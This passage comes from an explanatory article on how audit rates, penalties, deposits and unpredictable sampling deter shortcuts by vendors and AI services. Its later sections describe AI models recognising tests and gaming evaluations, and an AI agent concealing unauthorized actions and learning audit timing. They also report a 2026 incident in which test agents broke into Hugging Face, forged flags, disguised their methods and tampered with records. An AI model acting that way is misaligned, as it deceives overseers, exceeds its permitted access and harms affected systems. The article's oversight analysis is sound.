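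The best schedule depends heavily on what happens after a violation is discovered. In a variant by Ferguson and Melolidakis, a hauler has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can try to dump one in the river each day. Legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught, and the game continues after a catch. An inspector with a single inspection should use it on the first day with probability one half. The hauler's choice that day doesn't affect the rest of the game, so the inspector only has to make the expected cost of getting caught that day equal the cost of legal disposal.

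### Proof of Sampling

Networks that sell AI computation from many independent providers have implemented this theory in software. A user who requests a large model can't easily tell whether the provider ran a smaller, cheaper one. A cryptographic proof of each computation would show which model ran, but Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, cite a time of about 16 minutes to prove one run of a model with a million parameters. Llama2-70B, the model in their example, has 70,000 times as many.

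Under their protocol, each provider's server puts up a deposit, and a request goes through these steps:

1. The user sends the request to a randomly chosen server, which returns an answer and a hash, a short code computed from the answer.
2. With a fixed probability q, the protocol picks a second server at random, and the user sends it the same request. Otherwise the first server collects its reward R.
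3. If the two hashes match, both servers receive R and the user gets a discount.
4. If they differ, all the servers in the network vote on who was dishonest, and a verdict needs two thirds of the votes. A dishonest server loses an amount S from its deposit, and an honest one receives R.

Zhang and Wang prove that honest work by everyone is the only equilibrium if

q > C/((1 − z)(R + S)),

where C is the cost of running the model and z is the share of servers that may be colluding (their paper calls it r). This is the threshold g/(rL) with other labels. A server that doesn't run the model saves C, and if the network catches it, it loses both the reward and the deposit. The check fails when the second server is in on the fraud, so 1 − z takes the place of the detection rate. In their example, R is 1.2 times the cost of a run, S is 150 times that cost, and 10% of the servers collude. The protocol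 then needs to repeat only 0.735% of requests.

The paper compares this with a system in which validators decide for themselves whether to check a result. That system has a mixed equilibrium like the one for the invoices, and with similar figures 0.98% of requests end in undetected fraud. For someone who makes 50 requests a day, that is about one every two days. The first system does better because it is committed to a set rate of checking, which the software applies even if every server has been honest for years.

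The result depends on several assumptions. Two honest servers must produce exactly the same answer, so the network fixes the random seed and uses arithmetic that gives identical results on different machines. At least two thirds of the votes must be correct. Each server must also afford a deposit many times larger than its reward, which not every vendor of ordinary work could do.

The most doubtful assumption is that two servers' answers match only if both are honest or they are colluding. Suppose many servers independently switch to the same smaller model. With the same seed and arithmetic, they would all return the same wrong answer, and the comparison would pass. The proof therefore seems not to cover a very natural shortcut, which servers could all take to save money without any agreement. A client who checks invoices with the same cheap model that its vendor uses would have this problem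 too.

*EigenAI* (2026) describes a later network with two kinds of checks. In a light audit, a few randomly chosen machines repeat a computation but can't impose a penalty. A full challenge can take the operator's deposit if two thirds of a committee agree the answer was wrong. The paper argues that even a small background chance of inspection keeps operators honest, and that cheating has a negative expected payoff at "any reasonable challenge probability". The threshold formula sets a stricter condition, which is that the chance of a check must exceed g/(rL). A light audit adds to deterrence only if it leads to a full challenge or makes the operator lose business.

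An operator could also cheat and then leave with its deposit. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) deals with this by locking the deposit for a period after the operator asks to withdraw it, so the network can still take it if the fraud is discovered. Honest behavior is then stable if operators care enough about future earnings. How much they must care falls with a larger penalty, stronger baseline audits or a longer lock, and rises with the profit from cheating. A client can do the same for the last batch of a contract by withholding part of the fee until it has finished checking the work.

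## How large must penalties be, and what limits them?

### Trading frequency for severity

In the threshold q = g/(rL), only the product of the audit rate and the penalty matters, so a client that doubles the penalty can halve its checks. A check costs $15 and a harsher clause costs almost nothing to write, so the cheapest deterrent seems to be a tiny audit rate with an enormous penalty. Economists usually trace this argument to Becker's 1968 essay, which treats the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as separate choices for the public.

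In one version of the model in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a client commits to inspecting a random share of AI output and pays the vendor for good results. The client can always gain by inspecting less often and proportionally raising the payment for a good inspected result. No best contract exists, because the cost of inspection can keep falling toward zero while the largest payment grows without limit. Such contracts would exceed any real budget and deter any vendor who is even slightly risk-averse. A best contract does exist if the client can't commit to an inspection rate, or if an inspection can only lower the vendor's pay.

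### What honest mistakes cost a careful vendor

The simplified game for one invoice assumed that careful work never contains defects. With the example's original figures, 1% of carefully coded invoices are defective, compared with 6% under the shortcut. A careful vendor will then pay penalties too, and only the difference between the two rates deters the shortcut:

q × r × (0.06 − 0.01) × L ≥ g.

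With r = 0.9 and g = $0.60, q × L must be at least $13.33. At an audit rate (q) of 3%, the vendor must lose at least about $444 (L) for each defect found, 222 times the fee for one invoice.

A careful vendor expects to pay q × r × 0.01 × L in penalties per invoice. At the threshold this is 12 cents, or $1,200 per batch, whatever the audit rate. The fee must cover this cost. In the example it does, and the vendor's profit falls from $1 to 88 cents per invoice, but a vendor with a thinner margin would have to raise its price. If the penalties go to the client, the client gets the 12 cents back on average.

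The average stays the same as checks become rarer, but the risk grows.

| Invoices checked | Cost of checks | Penalty per defect found | Chance that a careful vendor pays any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $4,500 | $444 | 93% |
| 30 | $450 | $4,444 | 24% |
| 10 | $150 | $13,333 | 9% |
| 1 | $15 | $133,333 | 0.9% |

The vendor can treat penalties as a regular expense when there are 300 checks, but with a single check, a careful vendor loses more than 13 batches' profit about once in every 110 batches. A small firm would go bankrupt from such a loss, or charge a lot for taking the risk.

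False alarms cost the careful vendor far more than its own defects do. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejects 5% of sound invoices, the penalty needed at a 3% audit rate rises only from $444 to $471. But the average amount the careful vendor pays in penalties rises from 12 cents to 83 cents per invoice, which is most of its profit. If an independent second reviewer with the same error rates must confirm each rejection, that amount falls to about 16 cents.

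A penalty can also be too large. At $444 and a 3% audit rate, each additional defect costs the vendor $12 on average, while an ordinary defect costs the client $50. The two amounts are equal at a penalty of about $1,850. Above that, the vendor would spend more to avoid an ordinary defect than the defect costs the client, and would pass that expense on to the client in its fee. Legal economists call this over-compliance, and Qazi (2026) points to the same effect in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*.

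### Penalizing the batch instead of the defect

If the client penalizes every defect, a careful vendor pays for errors that the client expected. The client can instead use the acceptance plan with 127 checks and penalize the vendor only if more than three invoices fail. With r = 0.9, the plan rejects 2.8% of careful batches and 91.6% of shortcut batches. A penalty of about $6,800 per rejected batch would then cancel the $6,000 saving.

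However, the vendor could take the shortcut on only a tenth of the invoices. That saves $600 and raises the chance of rejection from 2.8% to 9.4%, an added risk that costs the vendor $450 on average. The penalty must be about $13,500 to deter even the smallest shortcut. A careful vendor would then pay about $380 per batch on average, less than a third of what it pays under the charge per defect. The client also makes 127 checks instead of 300. Since $13,500 is less than the $20,000 fee, the client can enforce the penalty by paying after the check.

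*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) builds on earlier work that found a correspondence between optimal pay-for-performance contracts and optimal statistical tests. The better a test distinguishes careful work from shortcuts, the smaller the penalty needs to be.

The plan is harsh on an honest vendor whose defect rate is higher than the client assumed. If careful coding produced 3% defects, the vendor would lose the $13,500 on about 45% of batches.

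### When the vendor can lose only so much

Suppliers often limit their liability in the contract, for instance to the fees they received. A vendor with few assets can't pay a large penalty even if the contract has no such limit. Economists call this problem limited liability. If the vendor can lose at most a fixed amount per defect found, the client has to check at a rate of at least

q = g / (r × 0.05 × cap) = $13.33 / cap.

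| Cap per defect found | Minimum audit rate | Cost of checks per batch |
|---|---|---|
| $2 (the fee for that invoice) | Impossible | – |
| $20 | 67% | $100,000 |
| $100 | 13.3% | $20,000 |
| $444 | 3% | $4,500 |
| $1,000 | 1.3% | $2,000 |

If the vendor only refunds the $2 fee for each defective invoice, even checking the whole batch would not deter the shortcut, which saves the vendor 60 cents per invoice and adds only 9 cents in refunds. If the penalty is capped below $13.33 per defective invoice, no audit rate would deter the shortcut, and with a $100 cap the necessary checks cost as much as the vendor's entire fee. A cap equal to the fee for the whole batch is much less restrictive, because it allows the $13,500 penalty. The client therefore has reason to check whether a liability clause limits losses per item or per batch.

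Courts also limit penalties. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision, English courts have asked whether an agreed penalty is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in proper performance. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. A charge of $444 for a $50 defect looks punitive by either standard.

But a client who checks 3% of a batch and catches 90% of the defects in the sample will find only one defect in 37, so each defect found represents about $1,850 in losses. The client could write the same charge as a price reduction of $12 for every defect the sample implies. That wording is easier to defend, though a court might still reject the extrapolation. The $133,333 penalty after a single check would be very hard to defend because it amounts to treating one bad invoice as proof that the whole batch was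 bad.

### Deposits and future business

A deposit guarantees that money is available to pay the penalty when the client finds a defect. It also ties up the vendor's capital, and even a careful vendor will lose some of the deposit to honest mistakes and false alarms. The vendor will accept the contract only if the fee covers both costs.

Qazi works out when a deposit is enough by itself. The paper deals with networks that pay independent providers for services such as storage or computing. In each period, the provider works honestly or cheats, and an audit returns a pass or a fail. After a fail, the provider loses some or all of its deposit and earns less during a period of probation. For each way of cheating, Qazi divides the gain by the increase in the chance of failing. The highest of these figures is the deterrence ratio. Under the model's assumptions, honest work is the provider's best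 choice if and only if

lost deposit + discounted loss of future earnings ≥ deterrence ratio.

The invoice figures follow the same rule. With a charge per defect, the ratio is $13.33 if the client checks every invoice and $444 if it checks 3%. Under the acceptance plan, the ratio is about $13,500, and the highest ratio comes from very small shortcuts.

Suppose the vendor can put only $5,000 at risk on each batch. The other $8,500 of the penalty has to come out of its future income. If the vendor values income from the next batch at 95% of income today, the client could cut the next fee by about $8,900 after a rejection. The vendor would then receive $11,100 for a batch that costs it $10,000 to code carefully. If the reduced fee didn't cover its costs, the vendor would leave.

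Qazi finds that one step of probation is the cheapest design. In a long probation at the same low pay, a provider gains almost nothing from passing the next audit, so it has less reason to work honestly. The threat of losing future business works only if that business pays well. In the paper's numerical example, honest work costs 10 units per period, the largest possible deposit is 10 and the deterrence ratio is 20. The provider then has to earn 13.5 on probation and about 24 in good standing.

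A client might drop the vendor after the first rejected batch. Under the 127-check plan, a careful vendor would last about 35 batches on average. If it makes a profit of $10,000 per batch and discounts as before, losing the client costs it about $123,000, far more than the $13,500 needed. If competition has cut its profit to $500 per batch, the loss is about $6,200. The vendor has to make at least $1,100 per batch for the threat of being dropped to work without any other penalty. A client that bargains the price down to cost therefore has to rely on deposits or withheld fees.

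Dropping vendors also punishes honest ones. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies audits in settings without payments and notes that random audit errors may eliminate truthful participants. A dishonest vendor, meanwhile, may return under a new name. In Qazi's model, this is unattractive only if the lost deposit, the cost of a new identity and the income forgone while the remaining deposit is locked add up to at least the benefit of escaping probation.

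Qazi considers sampled AI output the hardest case. A storage provider that discards data will almost certainly fail a cryptographic test, so a modest deposit is enough to deter it. But a cheap AI model's work may pass nearly as often as the expensive model's. The deterrence ratio then becomes so large that no affordable deposit covers it, and most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing future business. No penalty based on a pass or fail can deter cheating that doesn't raise the chance of failing. For example, no such penalty would deter a vendor from taking shortcuts only on software subscriptions, where the bookkeeper's outdated guide hides the errors.

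### Audits that depend on what the vendor reports

In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly state verification, a lender must pay to find out what a borrower earned. If checks can't be random, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims it can't pay. The borrower gains nothing by overstating its income, so the lender doesn't need to audit high reports.

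Random audits can keep reports as honest as certain audits would, with fewer investigations. Kim Border and Joel Sobel (1987) studied a person who can't pay more than they own, and found that the chance of an audit should fall as reported wealth rises. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) studied people who dislike risk. In both theories, a person whose audit confirms an honest report should end up better off than if they hadn't been audited.

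Rewarding confirmed claims lets the client audit less. Suppose the client pays $2 for an ordinary invoice and $3 for one that the vendor reports as handwritten, so a false claim gains $1. If an audit always exposes a false claim and the vendor then loses $20, the client has to audit at least 5% of the handwritten claims. It doesn't need to audit the ordinary ones, since no vendor would lie to earn less. Now suppose the client pays only 80 cents of the extra dollar at once, and adds $5 whenever an audit confirms a claim. An audit rate of 4% is then enough, and an honest vendor still earns an average of $1 extra. Continuing this way, the client could pay 20 cents at once, offer an $80 reward and audit only 1% of the claims. Saig and colleagues found the same escalation. In practice, the vendor's dislike of risk limits it.

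Rewards are expensive if nearly everyone earns them. The client could deter the coding shortcut with a $444 bonus for each checked invoice that passes, instead of a $444 penalty for each that fails. At a 3% audit rate, the bonuses would cost an average of about $13 per invoice, more than six times the vendor's fee.

A cheap measurement can also serve as the report that triggers an audit. In one experiment, Saig and colleagues used the length of an AI answer as the first signal and human judgment as the more expensive check. Under the best contract, the client inspected only short answers, paying 47 cents if an inspected answer beat a reference answer, and paid 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it. Assuming a good answer was worth $2, the client gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than under the best contract that didn't adapt inspections to the first signal.

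### One audit policy for many vendors

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, by Das, Yu and Zhang, extends this theory to many small participants. In the handwriting example, honesty and lying pay equally well at an audit rate of exactly 5%. The paper's model assumes that participants then choose the response that is worst for the client, so the client has to check slightly more than 5%. This makes an exact optimum impossible in some cases, though the client can get arbitrarily close.

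The paper confirms Becker's trade-off under its assumptions. If the penalty doubles, the client can halve the audit rate without changing anyone's behavior, and neither the client nor society as a whole is worse off. But every check in the model is perfect, so honest participants never pay a penalty. Das and his coauthors leave noisy checks to future work.

They also find that the client gains nothing by changing its audit rates after seeing all the reports, provided that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms and each participant is too small to affect the totals. The second condition fails for a vendor that handles the entire batch, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from adapting the checks in the invoice example.

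With a fixed audit budget, widespread lying makes each lie less likely to be caught. Suppose many small vendors share the 10,000 invoices, of which 1,000 are handwritten. If everyone is honest, a few more than 50 audits check over 5% of the handwritten claims. But if every vendor claims that all its invoices are handwritten, 60 audits cover only 0.6% of the claims, and every vendor profits from lying. The paper proves that no policy can rule out this outcome unless the budget exceeds a threshold, which is 500 audits here.

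Tolerating false claims may even be the best option. If 9,000 of the invoices really were handwritten, deterring all false claims would take about 450 checks and cost $6,750, but it would save the client only $1,000 in overpayments.

### Contracts that pay for quality

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), a vendor chooses which language model to use and how much text it may generate per problem, and the client sees neither choice. The client pays the vendor a fixed share of the output's value. Accuracy improves as the model generates more text, but levels off at a ceiling that is higher for the better model. If the vendor also needs a larger share to make the better model worth running at all, it uses the cheaper model until its share reaches a switching point.

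One test used mathematics problems and two versions of Llama 3.2, with accuracy ceilings of about 50% and 82%. The better version cost four times as much per unit of text. The predicted share at which a vendor would switch to it was 37%, and a learning algorithm playing the vendor switched at 41%. For another pair of models, the predicted share was above 100%, so no contract of this kind would get the vendor to use the more accurate one.

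Without limited liability, the vendor could pay the client a fixed sum in advance and keep the full value of the output. It would then bear the entire loss from poor work, so it would choose the efficient model. If the vendor can't make such a payment, the client has to give up part of the value to motivate it. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the client checks every output and leave random checks to future work.

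A payment rule can also fail because the client is free to leave. Velasevic and colleagues consider a client who pays for each success and stops after the first, such as someone who wants a single mathematical proof. The vendor earns one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the cheaper model if the better one costs more by a larger factor than it succeeds more often. In their data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but cost 3.4 times as much. A bonus for an unbroken record fails if the client leaves after the first failure, because the vendor can then never collect it. Velasevic and colleagues propose tying the payment to a running statistical test, much like the bets in an anytime-valid audit, so that the better model remains the vendor's better choice whenever the client stops.

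### Penalties along a chain of subcontractors

Suppose the vendor passes the coding to a subcontractor for $1.40 per invoice and keeps the other 60 cents. The subcontractor now decides whether to take the shortcut, and keeps the saving if it does. The client still has a contract only with the vendor.

If the client charges the vendor $444 per defect at a 3% audit rate, a shortcut by the subcontractor costs the vendor an extra 60 cents per invoice in penalties, the same amount the subcontractor saves. With any larger penalty, the two firms together lose money from the shortcut, however they divide it. The client therefore doesn't have to audit the subcontractor separately, provided the vendor can pay.

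The vendor now has the same problem the client had. It can require the subcontractor to repay every penalty, so that the client's checks deter both firms. If the subcontractor can't afford that, the vendor has to do its own checks before paying. Under the 127-check plan, the subcontractor needs to have $13,500 at stake, and its $14,000 fee is just enough. At $1.20 per invoice, the fee would be only $12,000, so the vendor would have to demand a deposit or make more checks. Fees usually shrink at each step down the chain, but the saving from a shortcut doesn't, so withholding the fee becomes a weaker deterrent.

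If the vendor has few assets, the penalties may bankrupt it while the subcontractor keeps its money. The client can protect itself with a deposit from the vendor, or with a right to audit the subcontractor and claim from it directly. The last firm in the chain may be a large company that supplies the AI model on standard terms. If those terms exclude liability for wrong answers, the vendor can't pass the penalty on and has to do its own testing of the model.

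*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a design, with no legal force, for markets in which AI agents hire one another. The hiring agent would be liable for any violation by the agent it hires, which would need to hold a certificate for the level of the task. The hiring agent's audit trail would also record the delegation so that investigators could trace a failure.

Tracing mistakes matters most when several firms contribute to the same item. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a game in which one AI agent can make costly queries that mainly help the next agent in its team. The same problem can arise in invoice processing. Suppose one subcontractor reads the documents and another assigns the codes. Each can save 30 cents per invoice by cutting corners, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the defect rate. If nobody can tell who caused a defect, deterring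 both firms requires each to lose $444 whenever the client finds one. Splitting a single $444 penalty between them would deter neither. If records show which firm made the mistake, the client can charge that firm alone. If both firms make equally many honest mistakes, a careful firm's average penalty then falls from 12 cents to 6 cents per invoice.

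## How must the sample be drawn so that the vendor cannot prepare for it?

A penalty deters only a vendor that can't tell which items the client will check. The detection formulas also depend on this, because they treat the defects as fixed before the draw. A client can meet this requirement by agreeing with the vendor on the full list of items, then having the vendor deliver and freeze all its results before the draw. A random source that neither side controls then picks the sample, and the client checks it before the two sides settle.

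### The list and the frozen batch

The agreed list fixes N. Without that list, the vendor decides what counts as an item. Suppose it splits the work into 20,000 items, half of them trivial, such as cover sheets that need no account code. If 500 invoices are wrong, they make up 2.5% of the items instead of 5%, and a sample of 59 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them, instead of 95%. The formula (1 − D/N)^n is still correct for the 20,000 items, but the client wanted to know about the 10,000 invoices. When the two sides agree on the list, they should also agree on the sample size, how many failures are allowed and what counts as a defect.

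The acceptance formula fails if the vendor can still change its work after the client draws the sample. Under the 127-check plan, a shortcut batch should pass only 5% of the time. But a vendor that learns which 127 invoices the client picked can recode just those carefully, for $127, and keep $5,873 of its $6,000 saving. The batch then passes about 96% of the time, the same rate as a batch coded carefully throughout.

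For invoices, the client only needs a complete copy of the results before the draw. If the vendor keeps some of the material that the client wants to check, such as records of how it did the work, it can instead send a cryptographic hash commitment to that material before the draw. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. When the vendor later sends the file, the client can recompute the code to confirm that the vendor hasn't altered the file. The commitment also protects the vendor, because the client can't swap in a wrong answer and claim a defect.

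An account code has so few possible values that a client could hash them all and find the match. The vendor prevents this by adding a long random string, called a salt, before hashing. It can also combine the hashes of all 10,000 invoices in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the batch. To prove later that one invoice belonged to the frozen batch, the vendor has to reveal only that invoice, its salt and about 14 other hashes.

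A commitment shows that the vendor hasn't changed its results since the freeze. It doesn't show that they were right.

### A draw that neither side controls

A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sample. Whoever chooses the seed can try thousands in private and keep one that gives the sample they want. Suppose the vendor took the shortcut on 1,000 invoices and knows which ones. About one seed in 500 gives a sample of 59 that avoids them all, so if the vendor chooses the seed, it can find one of these and the detection formula no longer holds.

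A client that wants a refund can also cheat, by trying seeds until one produces a sample that fails the batch. If it already knows of 20 wrong codes in a careful batch, about one seed in 10,000 puts at least four of them into the 127-check sample, which is enough to reject the batch. The vendor's risk of a wrongful rejection then rises from the planned 4% to near certainty.

To prevent both, each side can choose a secret number, send the other a salted hash of it, and reveal the number once both hashes have arrived. The sum of the two numbers determines the seed, which neither side can steer as long as the other chose its number at random. A side that dislikes the sum might refuse to reveal its number, so the contract has to treat a refusal as a loss.

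The two sides can also use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. The contract should specify which number to use, such as the first one published after the client confirms delivery. Otherwise one side could wait for a number it likes. The client must accept only one frozen version of the batch, or the vendor could prepare several and present whichever one suits the draw.

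Once the draw is public, the vendor has to hand over every selected item. If it could withhold some, it would withhold the bad ones, and the detection rate r for those would drop to zero. This is another reason to count a missing item as a defect.

The settlement then has to follow the agreed rule, because the threshold g/(rL) assumes that the vendor actually loses L. In the penalty example, a $444 charge per defect was just enough at a 3% audit rate. If the vendor expects the client to waive half the charges, the client has to raise the audit rate to 6%.

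### Planted items

A client can plant items whose correct answers it already knows instead of re-checking new ones. Suppose it mixes 200 invoices from last year's audited books into the new batch. At the vendor's fee of $2 each, this costs $400, and a computer compares the codes. Re-checking 200 new invoices would cost $3,000, and the bookkeeper would make mistakes. Planted items avoid those mistakes if the known answers are right.

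Unlike planted items, a random re-check directly supports a guarantee about D, because its sample comes from the batch. If the vendor codes all 200 planted invoices correctly, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate for invoices like those. To apply that bound to the batch, the client has to assume that the real invoices are equally difficult and that the vendor treats both kinds alike.

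The second assumption fails if the vendor can recognize the planted items, because it can then work carefully on those and take the shortcut on the rest. A vendor that recognizes none of the 200 will make about 12 errors on them. One that recognizes 80% will make about four, and one that recognizes all of them will make about two, the same as an honest vendor. The real invoices have a 6% error rate in all three shortcut cases. Even a vendor that can only narrow the planted items down to a tenth of the batch can code that tenth carefully and still keep about 90% of the saving.

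An AI model can recognize a test and change its behavior without any decision by the vendor. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, calls this evaluation gaming and warns that it already threatens the validity of some audits. The paper examines how AI systems may become harder to audit, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities.

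Test designers try to keep their questions secret and replace them often. MINT Research's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the benchmark organization MLCommons built its AILuminate test with reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. The newsletter also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who write that Google can't see the evaluator's test prompts. Secrecy protects against memorized answers, but a model may still recognize a new question as a test by its style.

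Planted items can deter the vendor as well as measure its work if the vendor can't tell them from real ones. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, a theoretical paper, considers hiding from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty can lead a misaligned system to reveal itself sometimes, and can also push it to behave as its principal wants. In the invoice example, if 3% of the items are planted and unrecognizable, a charge of $400 per error is enough to deter the shortcut. With re-checks of real items, the charge had to be $444 because re-checks miss one defect in ten.

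A client can use both methods and compare the results. Suppose it finds 2 errors in 200 planted invoices and 8 in 127 real ones. If the vendor's error rate were the same for both kinds, a split at least that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The client should then suspect that the planted invoices are easier or that the vendor recognizes them.

### ReplayAudit

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the commit-then-draw order to fine-tuning, in which a vendor trains an existing language model further on a client's data. The client receives a finished model and a record of the training, but can't tell from these whether the vendor skipped steps, changed the settings or made up the record.

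Before training, the two sides fix the starting model, the settings, the dataset and the sampling rule. During training, the vendor uses a salted hash to commit to a record of each step and periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the training state. When training ends, the vendor seals the entire record. The auditor then combines the first beacon number published after the seal with a code from the sealed record, and the result determines which steps to check.

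To check a step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the results with the sealed record, which they must match exactly. If the auditor tolerated small differences, a dishonest vendor could use them to change the model gradually. In tests on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. The recording and the computing settings needed for exact replay lengthened training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, with almost all of the increase due to the settings.

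Xia and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a 100-step run in which they had planted two false entries in the record and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random. The first seven passed, and the eighth exposed a false entry, which gave the size of a change to the model as zero when it was about 0.085. The random audit stopped there, but separate targeted checks caught the other false entry and the skipped update. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363. This test used random numbers from the auditor's own computer instead of a public beacon. In a smaller test that did use a beacon, the auditor caught a fabricated update.

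The design also ranks the steps by how unusual the vendor's reported figures are, and gives the most unusual 15% about 80% of the checks. In 200-step runs, this group contained 9 of 15 steps in which the vendor had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls how strongly each step changes the model), but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. With sample sizes set for a 90% chance of selecting a violation, the ranking cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, and raised it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose these sample sizes using their knowledge of where the violations were, which a real client wouldn't have.

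The vendor also writes the figures that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the falsified steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps remained in the top group. The auditor then needed 92 checks, compared with 74 for a purely random draw. A client that lets a vendor's reports guide the sample should therefore choose a good share of its checks at random.

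If the auditor selects 10 of 200 steps at random, the hypergeometric formula gives a 5.00% chance of selecting at least one falsified step when one step is falsified, 22.83% when five are and 40.85% when ten are. The real chance of detection can be higher because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step. Xia and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate how large a penalty must be to make cheating unprofitable on average. The penalty must exceed (1 − P)/P times the gain from cheating, where P is the chance of detection.

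| Falsified steps | Chance of detection | Penalty ÷ gain, if detection cancels the gain | Penalty ÷ gain, if the vendor keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19 | 20 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 3.38 | 4.38 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 1.45 | 2.45 |

The paper's figures apply when the vendor gains only if the violation goes undetected. A vendor that skips work has already saved the computing cost when the auditor catches it, so the last column, which uses 1/P, fits that case better. Larger frauds still need larger penalties, even though the ratios fall. If each falsified step saves $1 that the vendor keeps, the penalty has to exceed $20 for one step, about $22 for five and about $24 for ten.

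A successful audit shows only that the checked parts of the training match the record. It wouldn't reveal harmful data that both sides had agreed to use. The penalty figures are theoretical, since Xia and colleagues didn't set up a deposit or test whether anyone was deterred.

### When an agent can hide the evidence

Freezing the results stops a vendor from changing them after the draw, but the vendor may already have hidden the evidence. Gans and Holden (2026) model this problem for an AI agent and the company that runs it in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* The agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the unauthorized one. The company commits to random audits and sets the penalties.

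The company also writes the objective that the agent is trained to pursue, so a penalty can be a deduction from the agent's score. Such a deduction can be far larger than anything a firm with limited assets could pay. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can then deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- Evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn before it acts whether an audit is coming.
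- The company can scale up the penalty beyond the loss of the task's reward.

The first condition changes the formula for the audit rate. For each way of concealing a violation, let c be its cost to the agent and r the detection rate that remains. The threshold becomes

q = (1/L) × the largest value of (g − c)/r.

If the agent conceals nothing, c is zero and the formula reduces to g/(rL). In the simplified game for one invoice, with L = $20, suppose a vendor could spend 50 cents to cut the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.1. The threshold would rise from 3.3% to 5% for a vendor that saves 60 cents with the shortcut, and from 5% to 20% for one that saves 90 cents.

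If the 50 cents bought complete concealment, r would be zero and the threshold infinite for both vendors, so no audit rate or penalty would deter them. The client would have to get better evidence, reduce the gain from the shortcut, or make concealment more expensive than that gain.

With the same numbers, more auditing can lead to better-hidden violations. At a 2% audit rate, both vendors take the shortcut and neither hides it, because concealment costs 50 cents, more than it would save them in penalties. The client catches 1.8% of the spoiled invoices. At 10%, the vendor that would save 60 cents by taking the shortcut works carefully instead. The other still takes the shortcut but now hides it, and the client catches only 1% of its spoiled invoices despite checking five times as many. Gans and Holden prove that the catch rate among remaining violators can fall as auditing increases, and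 that the harm each of them does to third parties can rise. A client that finds fewer violations after increasing its checks therefore can't conclude from that alone that the problem has shrunk.

A vendor that can find out whether an audit is coming can avoid the penalty. Suppose it saves 60 cents with the shortcut and can pay 10 cents to learn whether the client will check an invoice. It takes the shortcut only when no check is coming, so it never pays a penalty and the size of L doesn't matter. Its average gain is (1 − q) × $0.60 − $0.10, which is positive unless the client checks at least 83% of the invoices. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when agents can learn of audits in advance, the audit rate has a minimum that no penalty can lower. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, because advance warning is then worth the most to the agent. If the sample is drawn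 after the freeze, the vendor has nothing to learn in advance.

The paper is theoretical and has not been peer reviewed. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* points out that the paper's result about concealment is a prediction, not a measured failure rate. Gans and Holden acknowledge two ways AI agents may differ from people. A penalty written into the objective may not change what an agent prefers to do, and concealment may take none of the agent's own resources if it uses the company's computers.

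Even so, the result gives clients a reason to check who controls the evidence. The invoice client has the original documents, so the vendor can't erase the proof of a wrong code. A client that relies on logs of the vendor's activity is in a weaker position unless a system outside the vendor's control writes them.

### The Hugging Face incident as an audit failure

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to the July 2026 incident in which AI agents from an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Investigators estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

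Each agent was supposed to exploit a particular security flaw and submit the "flag", a string of text that proved it had succeeded. Many tasks couldn't be completed as instructed. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They then spent days trying to disguise how they had obtained the flags, because the published description of the test led them to expect a check of their methods. OpenAI's grader didn't check their methods, so the effort didn't raise their scores.

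About one in five agents looked into tampering with its own records, and some succeeded, ITWeb reports. Gans and Holden nevertheless find that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it. In their reading, the other two conditions were not met. The agents expected at worst to be disqualified and lose the credit for the task, and those that thought they had already been disqualified had nothing left to lose. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to find out how it worked. The investigators concluded that the agents searched for exposed credentials largely for this reason.

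This explains much of what happened, but the model differs from the incident in two ways. The agent in the model knows the true odds of an audit, whereas the real agents were preparing for a check that didn't exist. The model's agent also acts on its own payoff, while Mint's opinion article *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* describes agents that risked their own tasks to gather information for the group. A larger individual penalty might have had little effect on them.

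### Credit for stopping

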